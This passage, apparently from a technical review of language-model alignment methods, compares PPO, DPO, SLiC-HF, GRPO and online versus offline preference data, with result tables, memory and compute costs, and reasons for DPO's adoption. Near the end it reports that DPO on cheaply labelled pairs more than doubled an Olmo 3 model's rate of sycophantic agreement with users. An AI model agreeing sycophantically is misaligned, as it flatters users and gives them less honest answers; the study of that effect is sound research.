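| Helpfulness | Hinge, with π_ref (normalised SLiC) | 22.9 | 36.0 | 38.6 |
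| Helpfulness | Hinge, without π_ref | 15.7 | 30.7 | 32.6 |

The source of the response pairs affected scores more than the choice of loss did. Switching from stored pairs to RSO samples raised the score by an average of 5.7 points on summaries and 16.5 on helpfulness across the three losses. The best and worst losses, averaged over the three sources, were 3.8 points apart on summaries and 8.5 on helpfulness, and most of that gap came from leaving out the reference model. DPO and normalised SLiC, which differ only in the shape of the loss, were 0.9 points apart on summaries and 2.4 on helpfulness.

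The ranking of the losses depends on the judge. A second judge, a reward model built on the smaller PaLM 2-S, gave the hinge loss without π_ref the highest scores on summaries for all three sources. RSO samples were the best data by both judges' scores.

Human raters also preferred the RSO policies, but their ranking of the other two sources differed from PaLM 2-L's. When they chose the best of three summaries from policies trained with the DPO loss, they picked RSO 48% of the time, stored pairs 21% and SFT samples 10%. On helpfulness, they preferred SFT samples to stored pairs, picking RSO 31% of the time, SFT samples 22% and stored pairs 15%.

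The sampled data in the experiment also has an advantage unrelated to where the responses came from. A ranking model with 11 billion parameters labelled the sampled pairs, while the policies trained on stored pairs learned from the human labels with 770 million parameters. When Liu and colleagues increased the DPO policy to 11 billion parameters, the gap on summaries almost vanished, with scores of 85.0 for stored pairs, 85.7 for SFT samples and 86.0 for RSO samples. The gap on helpfulness was still large, with scores of 52.8, 66.8 and 70.3, respectively.

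Selecting good candidates explains much of RSO's lead over plain SFT samples. Trained on pairs from a knockout tournament among all 64 unfiltered summaries, the smaller policy scored 71.1, close to the 71.9 it scored with RSO.

### The same responses in a different order

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, varied the source of the compared responses but always trained with the squared loss of IPO. They used the Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They relabelled all the pairs with a "golden" preference model of 11 billion parameters, which they used in place of human judges.

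The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. The online policy trained on its own responses, which a preference model labelled. This model was the same size as the policy (770 million parameters) and had learned from the same relabelled pairs, so online training used no extra golden labels.

Even so, the online policies generally won more often at a given KL divergence, and their best results were higher on all four tasks. The advantage was clear on summaries and helpfulness and smaller on the other two. Tang and colleagues tuned only the offline runs' settings, so poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the difference.

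To test whether online data are better simply because they cover a wider range of responses, the researchers saved all the labelled pairs from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run. With the pairs in random order, the new policy did little better than the ordinary offline policy, except perhaps on Chatbot Arena. This shuffled run used the same responses and labels as the online run, so neither coverage nor the labelling model can explain why it did worse. But its pairs no longer matched what the policy was writing at the time. Light shuffling did no harm, so the match doesn't have to be exact.

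Training on better responses didn't close the gap either. When the fully trained online policy wrote both responses in every pair, an offline policy trained on them was only slightly better than the SFT model. Offline training worked better when the SFT model had written at least one of the two responses. A likely reason is that comparing two excellent responses gives a weaker model little direct information about which of its current behaviors to drop.

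These experiments are also evidence against using the classification view to predict how a policy will behave. The offline policies learned to pick the preferred response in 60% to 70% of the stored pairs. The online policies stayed just below 50%, no better than guessing, but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy on the stored pairs had little relation to the quality of the responses they wrote.

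The evidence is limited because the policies were small by current standards and a model judged all the results. Tang and colleagues also did not run PPO, because its loss has no obvious offline version. Their online and offline policies differ in the source of their data, so the results apply to RLHF only to the extent that PPO benefits from fresh responses in the same way.

### How fresh the responses need to be

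In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested settings between the two extremes and included a reinforcement learning method. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, and varied how often they copied the latest parameters of the model being trained to the model generating the responses. Offline DPO used only responses from the starting model. Online DPO copied the parameters after every update, and semi-online DPO did so after every 5, 10 or 100 updates.

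The reinforcement learning method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that has no value model. It generates several responses to a prompt and sets each one's advantage to its reward minus the group's average reward.

Lanchantin and colleagues trained some policies on mathematics problems, where a program checked the final answer, and others on users' requests to a chatbot, where an existing reward model scored the responses. Math500 and NuminaMath test mathematics. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test responses to general requests, which GPT-4o judged here.

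| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

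Online DPO did much better than offline DPO, although both used the same loss, starting model and kind of judge. Online DPO and GRPO used different losses but had similar results, and combining the two losses brought no further gain on mathematics. These results support the same conclusion as the RSO comparison. The experiment was also better controlled, because within each task the same judge assessed the training responses for every policy, and all those responses came from the starting model or later versions of it.

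The offline row also gives a rough idea of how much improvement sample-and-rank, SLiC-HF's second variant, might miss by not training online, since both use one batch of responses from the starting model. With the DPO loss, such data brought a little over half of the online gain on Math500 but only about a quarter on AlpacaEval.

Part of the online advantage may come from extra judgements. Each new response gets its own judgement, and on mathematics these are based on known answers, so the online policies received more correct information than the offline one. On chat, the reward model was fixed and could be wrong, so the large gap there is more surprising.

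Refreshing every 100 updates was enough on mathematics but made training too unstable on chat. The researchers trained on only 1,000 chat prompts, and 32 updates made a full pass over them.

Training on fresh responses also caused problems. On mathematics, online DPO's responses shrank drastically in some runs that kept the reference model fixed, and accuracy fell too. On chat, responses tended to grow because the reward model scored longer responses higher, so Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted reward to choose checkpoints. They also tried adding an imitation term for the preferred response, and found no benefit on mathematics. They think this is because the preferred responses lost little probability in their runs. Online training may therefore reduce the need for such a term, which protects against that loss in offline training.

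### The case for good offline data

Some results from the same experiments support offline training. In Tang and colleagues' tests, shuffled online pairs nearly matched online training on Chatbot Arena. When plain imitation of the better response in each pair replaced the IPO loss, shuffled online pairs did as well as live ones, and on Chatbot Arena even the ordinary stored pairs were enough. The gap between online and offline training also narrowed slowly as policies got larger. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training on stored pairs lowered an 11-billion-parameter DPO policy's score on summaries by only one point.

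On this view, offline methods fail mainly because developers train on unsuitable pairs, and collecting pairs more carefully would remove most of the difference. The argument is strongest when the policy needs to change only slightly from the SFT model. One good batch of pairs may then be enough, because the SFT model's responses still resemble what the policy produces at the end of training.

The case for offline data is weaker for longer training. Producing the shuffled online pairs requires a completed online run. The semi-online results on mathematics show that a batch can be used for 100 updates, but they depend on replacing it afterwards. Tang and colleagues accept that offline methods need not do worse, and point out that an offline method with repeatedly updated data is in effect an online one. In their tests, a fixed set of pairs close to the SFT model's output still fell short on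 summaries and helpfulness. Good offline data can therefore close the gap on some tasks, but the evidence doesn't show that it generally closes most of it.

### Where online DPO belongs

Online DPO takes its loss from DPO and its data from RLHF. A single update shows how close it is to reinforcement learning. Suppose the policy writes two answers to a mathematics problem, one right and one wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0. GRPO gives them advantages of ½ and −½, so its update moves the parameters in the direction

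½ · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, DPO's weight on every pair is also ½. Its update is GRPO's multiplied by β, so the first updates of online DPO and GRPO point in the same direction. Neither method updates the model on a pair whose answers are both right or both wrong. The methods diverge later because DPO reduces its weight on a pair as the policy comes to favor the preferred answer more strongly than the reference model does, while GRPO relies on a separate KL penalty.

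Offline DPO uses the same formula, but its effect depends on which model wrote the answers. If the current policy wrote both, the average update points in the direction that most increases the policy's share of right answers, but this isn't generally true if another model wrote them.

Online DPO belongs with RLHF in both how it trains and the results it produces. It needs a judge for new responses and must generate text throughout training, which the original DPO avoided. Because of its loss, a policy too limited to represent the best solution can still get stuck where RLHF would not. The theory of its data needs is also incomplete. The coverage theorems in *The Importance of Online Data* exclude methods that collect new preference labels during training, and the known result for online DPO, from Calandriello and colleagues, shows only that its average update is zero at the RLHF solution.

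## What experiments comparing the methods have found

DPO beat PPO in the first published comparison of the two, in the DPO paper. Two broader comparisons in 2024 found that PPO did better, and later results suggest that PPO's advantage is small on most tasks. Fewer researchers have compared DPO with SLiC, and their results depend on whether they trained normalised SLiC or a method close to the published SLiC-HF.

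### DPO's early lead

In Rafailov and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-2 Large completed film reviews from their opening words, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the completions were. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Errors in a learned reward model can't explain that result, so PPO must have optimised a correct reward poorly.

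Rafailov and colleagues then used the Reddit comparisons to train the same GPT-J model with each method, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. When the models always chose the most probable next token, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. When tokens were chosen more randomly, the quality of PPO's summaries could fall to that of the original GPT-J's, while the quality of DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%. The researchers hardly tuned β, so these figures may understate how well DPO can perform.

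The DPO paper's third test, on dialogue, provides little evidence about PPO. The researchers downloaded a public PPO model instead of training one, and couldn't get it to beat an untuned base model. They used the best of 128 sampled responses as a stand-in for PPO.

### Two comparisons that favoured PPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) also compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming. For dialogue, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's data. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. A reward model not used in training gave PPO an average score of 0.718 and DPO 0.611. An iterative version of DPO, which trained on the policy's own responses as labelled by a reward model, scored 0.678, closing about 60% of the gap.

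On the safety task, PPO gave safe responses 99.5% of the time and DPO 95.8%. PPO's responses were also far more helpful, but the scores reported for DPO match those of a policy trained only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, which teach little about helpfulness. Before the researchers removed the pairs with two safe responses, DPO scored 2.46 on helpfulness, above PPO's 1.69, but only 80.8% of its responses were safe. PPO still did better overall, scoring 4.47 on helpfulness and 99.6% on safety after the same extra SFT on safe responses that DPO had received.

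The gap was widest in programming. The starting model here was Code Llama 34B, and the reward came from running each program against test cases. The table gives the share of problems solved, with five programs per problem for APPS and ten submissions chosen from 1,000 programs for CodeContests.

| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
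| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO on stored pairs | – | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

After one pass over the stored pairs, the DPO policy wrote many meaningless snippets. Iterative DPO also ended below the SFT model.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller gap when training a general assistant. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, and used five preference datasets with at most 60,908 pairs each. For each dataset, they trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO, using a reward model trained on the same pairs. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories. The SFT model scored 56.8.

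| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO with all five training datasets, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. The choice of dataset had a much larger effect. DPO scored 6.3 points higher when trained on UltraFeedback than when trained on Chatbot Arena.

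PPO's advantage was also uneven across skills. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, leading on every dataset, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. It averaged 2.3 points higher on safety, almost entirely because of a 12.1-point lead on Chatbot Arena, and the two methods were about equally safe on the other four datasets. Ivison and colleagues also noticed that PPO models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems far more often than DPO models, which may explain part of PPO's lead on reasoning.

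### Why the results conflict

Changing only how PPO is tuned can reverse which method does better on programming tasks. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* tested a basic PPO set-up, then added three changes one at a time.

| PPO set-up | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% |
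| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% |

Normalising advantages means rescaling them so that their size stays similar from batch to batch. Without any of these changes, PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model it started from, and far fewer than iterative DPO. On dialogue, however, this basic version of PPO did better than both kinds of DPO. A weak PPO baseline could therefore explain some of DPO's early success, though how much depends on the task.

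The last change also alters the objective, because the reference model slowly follows the policy and the KL penalty no longer measures distance from the fixed SFT model. The theorems showing that DPO and RLHF have the same solution therefore don't apply to that version of PPO.

A better reward model raised PPO's overall score only slightly. Ivison and colleagues compared reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, both trained on UltraFeedback. When each was used to pick the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, the larger raised the average score on benchmarks that need long answers by 10.3 points and the smaller by 5.8. After PPO training, the policy trained with the larger reward model scored 62.8 across all the benchmarks, and the one trained with the smaller scored 62.2. Most of that difference came from school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

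Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on more varied data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8. However, the policy trained with the improved reward model using PPO performed slightly worse than the one trained with the original, scoring 61.6. As other experiments found, separate reward models may learn more from the same labels than a DPO policy does, but much of that advantage can be lost when PPO trains the policy.

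PPO can also be sensitive to the choice of training prompts. Ivison and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama 3 8B, where DPO scored 64.1 and PPO scored 65.8 with the larger reward model. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's training lowered its score to 58.9, mainly because its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The same kind of change had lowered the Tülu 2 policy's score by only 0.4 points. In another test, PPO with a large reward model and prompts from the mathematics benchmark's training set reached 62% accuracy, up from the SFT model's 46%. PPO can use such prompts without new labels, whereas ordinary DPO needs labelled responses to them.

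Later work suggests that DPO's failure at programming may not reflect a general weakness. In 2025 experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO roughly matched GRPO on mathematics. Their preference pairs contained only answers from the model being trained. In the programming experiment, the starting model often produced no correct program, so the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. Iterative DPO therefore learned partly from text that the model was unlikely to write. This may explain its poor results, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

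*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared PPO and DPO on three models, averaging scores over eight kinds of task. PPO scored higher than DPO on SmolLM-3B (4.94 to 4.70), lower on Llama-3.2-3B (6.23 to 6.45), and about the same on the third model (7.37 to 7.39). But neither method changed any model's starting score by more than 0.14, so these results are weak evidence about which method improves a model more.

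### DPO against normalised SLiC

*Generalized Preference Optimization* compared DPO with normalised SLiC, without an imitation term, on the Reddit summaries. The researchers trained with each loss for 20,000 steps at many values of β and two learning rates, and used the synthetic judge described earlier to evaluate the policy every 2,000 steps. DPO and normalised SLiC reached similar peak win rates, both at a β of about 10, while IPO needed a smaller β.

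In a second test, which used the settings of Calandriello and colleagues, PaLM 2 compared 2,000 summaries from each policy with those of a fixed opponent. The losses again performed about equally well, but now they all did best with β between 0.1 and 1. The best β thus depended more on the test than on the choice between DPO and normalised SLiC. The researchers also concluded that choosing the right β mattered more than choosing the loss. In the nine-way experiment by Liu and colleagues, DPO and normalised SLiC were within 2.4 points of each other on average.

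### DPO against SLiC-HF without a reference model

SLiC-HF did worse in a comparison that kept its original ranking term, a hinge loss on the policy's plain log-probabilities. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, combined this loss with an imitation term for the preferred response. Their version is close to the published method except for the imitation target.

Meng and colleagues used four starting models and tuned each method separately. For the two "base" models, they ran SFT themselves and then trained on UltraFeedback pairs, whose responses came from other models. Each of the two "instruct" models generated five responses to each prompt, and a ranking model picked the best and worst, much as in SLiC-HF-sample-rank.

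The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each policy's answers to 805 questions with its own answers. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) is similar to SLiC-HF but uses a logistic loss instead of a hinge loss. Like these two methods, SimPO (the paper's proposed method) uses no reference model, but it divides each response's log-probability by the response's length and requires a minimum margin between the preferred and rejected responses.

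| Starting model | SFT | SLiC-HF | CPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4 | 10.9 | 9.8 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.1 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.0 | 26.9 | 28.9 | 40.3 | 44.7 |

DPO beat SLiC-HF with all four models, by 2.7 to 13.4 points. On average, DPO scored 25.1, SLiC-HF 18.6 and CPO 18.3. CPO has the same logistic loss as DPO, but like SLiC-HF it uses plain log-probabilities instead of log-ratios and adds an imitation term. Most of SLiC-HF's deficit therefore seems to come from these two features rather than from its hinge loss.

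Length is a likely explanation. A method that compares plain log-probabilities has to raise the probability of a long preferred response a lot to put it above that of a short one, whereas DPO's comparison with the reference model cancels part of the effect of length. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO, its score on the Mistral base model fell from 21.5 to 11.9, close to SLiC-HF's 10.9, and the trained model began to write long, repetitive text.

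Length can't fully explain these results, though. RRHF, another method in the comparison, divides log-probabilities by length in a hinge loss with no margin and adds an imitation term. It scored 11.6, 25.3, 12.1 and 31.3 on the four models, better than SLiC-HF on three but below DPO on all four.

*ConfPO* (2025) lists DPO and SLiC-HF scores for the same four set-ups, and DPO again leads on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2, by 2.5 to 8.1 points. This may not be independent evidence, because both methods' Arena-Hard scores are identical to those of Meng and colleagues, which suggests that at least some of the results come from the earlier work.

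### When developers match the training stages and β

Some reported differences between direct methods shrink when researchers give each method the same training stages and equally careful tuning. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues tested this on eight methods, including DPO, IPO and SimPO but no version of SLiC, in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025). They tried at least six values of β for each method, combined with four learning rates.

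On the Reddit summaries, using Llama 3.2 3B with GPT-4o as the judge, DPO won 91.2% of 500 comparisons, IPO 91.4% and SimPO 91.6%. The SFT model won 35.6%. Seven of the eight methods scored between 90.2% and 92.6%, and chance could explain differences that small. Scores this close to 100% also leave little room for a better method to score noticeably higher.

In a harder test with Llama 3.1 8B, the training stages made a large difference. ORPO, which normally combines imitation and preference training in one stage, scored 14.8% on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2. When the researchers ran SFT first and then used only ORPO's preference loss, the score rose to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Someone comparing only the original ORPO with DPO might therefore have blamed ORPO's loss for a difference that came from the missing SFT stage.

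Gorbatovski and colleagues also prove that as β approaches zero, the updates of several methods, including IPO, point in the same direction as DPO's. The same reasoning applies to normalised SLiC, because with a small β, both its loss and DPO's keep the weight on every pair nearly constant until the log-ratio difference ρ becomes large. It doesn't apply to SLiC-HF with δ = 1, which gives some pairs zero weight from the first update.

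Their results are therefore consistent with the near-tie between DPO and normalised SLiC, but do not show whether better tuning would close SLiC-HF's gap. The gaps between better-performing direct methods also vary. Meng and colleagues found SimPO 7.5 points ahead of DPO on Arena-Hard with the Llama base model, but only 1.2 points ahead with the instruct model. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on a newer set of pairs in 2026, SimPO led by 1.1 points.

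### What judges and response length do to the scores

When GPT-4 judges the outputs, the wording of its instructions can change which method wins. In a comparison by Rafailov and colleagues, people preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when told to consider both conciseness and coverage of the important information, but 47% of the time when told to consider only coverage, which put PPO ahead. The researchers had noticed that GPT-4 with the simpler instructions preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. With the instructions about conciseness, GPT-4 agreed with individual people on 67% of these comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%).

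Benchmarks also differ in how they treat response length. AlpacaEval 2 offers both raw and length-adjusted win rates, while the Arena-Hard scores in these studies are raw. On the Mistral instruct model, Meng and colleagues found that CPO had the highest Arena-Hard score, 22.6, but trailed DPO by 3 points on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2. Across the experiments, CPO's responses were on average 50% longer than SimPO's. SLiC-HF also beat DPO on Arena-Hard with this model, by 18.9 to 16.3, but not in the other three set-ups. In *ConfPO*, SLiC-HF scored slightly higher than DPO on raw AlpacaEval 2 in two set-ups, but DPO scored higher in both after adjusting for length.

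*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* describes a similar reversal. A modified form of DPO generally improved length-adjusted scores, but with the Mistral instruct model it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 14.4 for ordinary DPO. Its responses were also shorter, with an average length of 468 compared with 513. The researchers suggest that it scored lower because the benchmark tends to give longer answers higher scores.

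Length normalisation can also complicate a comparison of losses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) uses SLiC-HF and DPO as baselines. To keep the comparison fair, it leaves out methods that normalise by length.

In another benchmark, MT-Bench, a judge rates answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. It barely separates the methods: SLiC-HF and DPO were within 0.2 points of each other on all four of Meng and colleagues' models, including the Llama instruct model, where DPO led by 13.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.

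Results for PPO also depend on the type of test. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, PPO beat DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but by only 0.1 across all their tests of instruction following. When they trained a PPO policy for longer, its results kept improving on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell, as did its score on IFEval, another instruction-following test.

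### No shared test of all three methods

None of these studies trains PPO, DPO and SLiC-HF from the same model, on the same comparisons and with the same budget. Meng and colleagues left PPO for future work, and Ivison and colleagues tested DPO as their only direct method. Zhao and colleagues compared SLiC-HF with stored outputs from OpenAI's PPO policy, which started from a different model.

The nearest substitute for a test of SLiC-HF is the dialogue experiment in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, which included RRHF, a related method. PPO scored 0.718, DPO 0.611 and RRHF 0.523, slightly below the SFT model's 0.532. Unlike SLiC-HF, RRHF divides log-probabilities by length and has no margin in its loss, so its score is a poor guide to how SLiC-HF would have done.

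Combining the separate results into a ranking of PPO, DPO and SLiC-HF would be risky, because PPO's lead over DPO comes mostly from models based on Llama 2, while DPO's lead over SLiC-HF comes from Mistral and Llama 3 models and different benchmarks. An experiment comparing all three would need a well-tuned PPO run and both versions of SLiC, with and without the reference model. In some runs, the direct methods would also need to train on fresh responses, as PPO does. Human judges would have to check at least some of the results, using responses of similar length.

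## Cost, and the choices developers have made

PPO keeps several models in memory during training and generates new text in every round. SLiC-HF and DPO both avoid most of this overhead, but developers have widely adopted only DPO. For many recent open models, developers use DPO and reinforcement learning one after the other, though the order varies between them.

### Models in memory

Zhao and colleagues compared the computing resources used by SLiC-HF with those used by OpenAI's PPO run on the Reddit summaries. They wrote p for the number of parameters in the policy.

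| | RLHF with PPO | SLiC-HF-sample-rank | SLiC-HF-direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra models | Reward, value, SFT | Ranking | None |
| Sampled responses | 1 million | 800,000 | None |
| Parameters in memory during training | 4p | p | p |
| Parameters updated at each step | 2p | p | p |

The 4p figure for PPO counts the policy, the value model, the reward model and the fixed SFT model, which were all the same size in OpenAI's work. A smaller reward model would lower the figure. In sample-and-rank, the ranking model was about 14 times as large as the main policy, but the ranking is finished before training begins, so the two models never have to be in memory at the same time.

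DPO needs the reference model's log-probabilities, and simple implementations keep that model in memory beside the policy, for a total of 2p. But the training pairs are fixed, so a developer can run the reference model over them once, store the results and unload the model. This requires storing two numbers per pair, or about half a megabyte for OpenAI's 64,832 comparisons.

For a model with 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, one copy of the weights takes 14 GB. The figures in the table are for runs in which all the models are the same size. GRPO is a variant of PPO that doesn't use a value model.

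| Method | Models in memory during training | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Policy, value, reward, reference | 56 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model and a KL penalty | Policy, reward, reference | 42 GB |
| GRPO with program-checked rewards and no KL penalty | Policy | 14 GB |
| DPO | Policy, reference | 28 GB |
| DPO with stored reference log-probabilities | Policy | 14 GB |
| SLiC-HF, either variant | Policy | 14 GB |

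Training also stores gradients and the optimiser's running statistics for every parameter it updates, and these often take more memory than the weights. PPO needs them for two models, so its disadvantage against SLiC-HF and DPO is larger in gigabytes than it appears in the table. DPO's reference model needs neither, because it isn't updated. Lambert says that storing the reference model's log-probabilities cuts peak memory by 50%, which is right for the weights alone but too high when gradients and optimiser statistics are included.

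The third row is close to current practice. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their reinforcement learning stage builds on GRPO and also drops the KL penalty, so its objective needs neither a value model nor a reference model. However, separate machines hold further copies of the policy to generate responses, and these offset part of the saving. The run for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 20 such machines, each with its own copy.

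### Generating responses

The sample counts for PPO and sample-and-rank are closer than they appear in Zhao and colleagues' table. For sample-and-rank, eight summaries for each of 123,169 posts would be about 985,000, and Zhao and colleagues describe the two totals as roughly equal in their text. The important difference is timing. OpenAI's PPO run generated its million summaries in batches of 512, so it needed almost 2,000 rounds, each of which had to wait for the previous update. In sample-and-rank, every summary comes from the same unchanged SFT model, so a developer can generate them in parallel on as many machines as are available.

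Long reasoning has greatly increased the computing needed to generate responses during training. The Reddit posters' summaries were at most 48 tokens long, while responses in the Olmo 3 reasoning runs averaged more than 10,000. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that generation used about 5 times as much computing as training for the 32-billion-parameter model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model. The training machines for the larger model spent 75% of their time waiting for responses.

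The same team reports that reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about five days on 224 GPUs, or some 27,000 GPU-hours, including at least a day lost to instability. DPO took about 18 hours for a full sweep of learning rates, with 64 GPUs per job, so a single job used at most about 1,150 GPU-hours. The ratio is more than 20 to 1, but it doesn't show how much compute each method needs for the same improvement, because the two stages had different purposes and the DPO figure leaves out the compute used to generate the pairs with other models.

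Online DPO gives up most of this saving. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes open models from a group of Swiss institutions led by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. For the 8-billion-parameter model, online DPO sampled 12 responses to each of 242,688 prompts. The total of 2.9 million responses was nearly three times as many as in the same model's reinforcement learning stage. A 27-billion-parameter judge model scored them, using 8 of the 24 machines.

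### Labels and settings

All three methods can use the same human comparisons, and OpenAI's set of about 64,000 was enough for each of them on the Reddit task. Developers now mostly avoid the expense of collecting human comparisons. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO and related methods contain synthetic preferences, in which a strong language model picks the better response.

Xu and colleagues generated responses with 24 models and had a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters score them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. They then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. They used no judge, assuming that the larger model usually does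 better.

A model can learn behavior the developer didn't intend from labels this cheap. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, whose DPO data combined 125,000 pairs made by this shortcut, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. Training on the shortcut pairs alone raised the rate more than training on the judged pairs alone.

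Settings are harder to compare, because a method with many settings isn't necessarily difficult to tune. *WildTrace* (2026) trained Olmo 3 models with both DPO and GRPO. Both methods needed a learning rate and a training length. DPO also needed β, while GRPO needed the number of responses per prompt, a sampling temperature, upper and lower clipping limits and the number of updates per batch. PPO adds a value model with its own settings. SLiC-HF needs the margin δ, the imitation weight λ and a choice of target text, and sample-and-rank also needs sampling settings. Zhao and colleagues describe SLiC-HF as easier to tune than PPO, but they never ran PPO, so they were relying on other people's experience with it.

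DPO also needs careful tuning. Lambert recalls that people took a while after its release to discover that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) then reported that the OLMo 2 models needed much higher rates for SFT and DPO than an existing recipe for Llama 3.1. Values of β don't transfer easily either. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, Xu and colleagues used β = 25 in offline DPO and β = 0.1 in online DPO. The offline version divides log-probabilities by response length, so for responses of 250 tokens, its β of 25 has the same effect as 0.1 in ordinary DPO.

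### Why SLiC-HF did not catch on

SLiC-HF came out less than two weeks before DPO. Lambert dates DPO's rise to October 2023, when the chat model Zephyr-β used it, and lists Tülu 2, Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and Tülu 3 among the models that followed. In an earlier version of his chapter, Lambert blamed "a combination of luck and effectiveness" for SLiC-HF's failure to spread. In the later version, he cites only "a combination of factors" and adds that it is always tricky to work out why people adopt a research method.

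Cost can't explain why developers have chosen DPO over SLiC-HF. SLiC-HF-direct needs no reference model, and Zhao and colleagues considered it almost as simple to build as ordinary fine-tuning. DPO isn't cheaper, though it costs about the same once a developer stores the reference log-probabilities.

Early adopters had little direct evidence that DPO was better than SLiC-HF. In the 2023 comparison by Liu and colleagues, the two automatic judges gave conflicting results on summaries. Meng and colleagues later found more clearly that DPO scored higher than a close relative of the published SLiC-HF, which makes effectiveness look like a good explanation for DPO's adoption in hindsight. But they ran those tests in 2024, after Zephyr had already made DPO popular.

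Developers had more evidence that DPO would work for their purposes than they had for SLiC-HF. Zhao and colleagues had tested SLiC-HF only on summaries, whereas Rafailov and colleagues had also tested DPO on dialogue and derived it from an objective developers already trusted. The summaries from SLiC-HF-direct also kept getting longer, which could have put off developers building chatbots.

It is harder to test whether luck helped DPO spread. Zephyr came out five months after DPO, which suggests that the paper alone wasn't enough to get developers to adopt the method, and that someone had to find settings that worked and publish a successful model. If the same effort had gone into SLiC-HF, it might have spread as well. After Zephyr, developers could copy a working DPO recipe, which gave DPO an advantage unrelated to its loss function.

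### Where recent recipes use DPO and reinforcement learning

The reports from open developers describe several different orders of training.

| Model | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (2024–2025) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct (2025) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Solar Open (2026) | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
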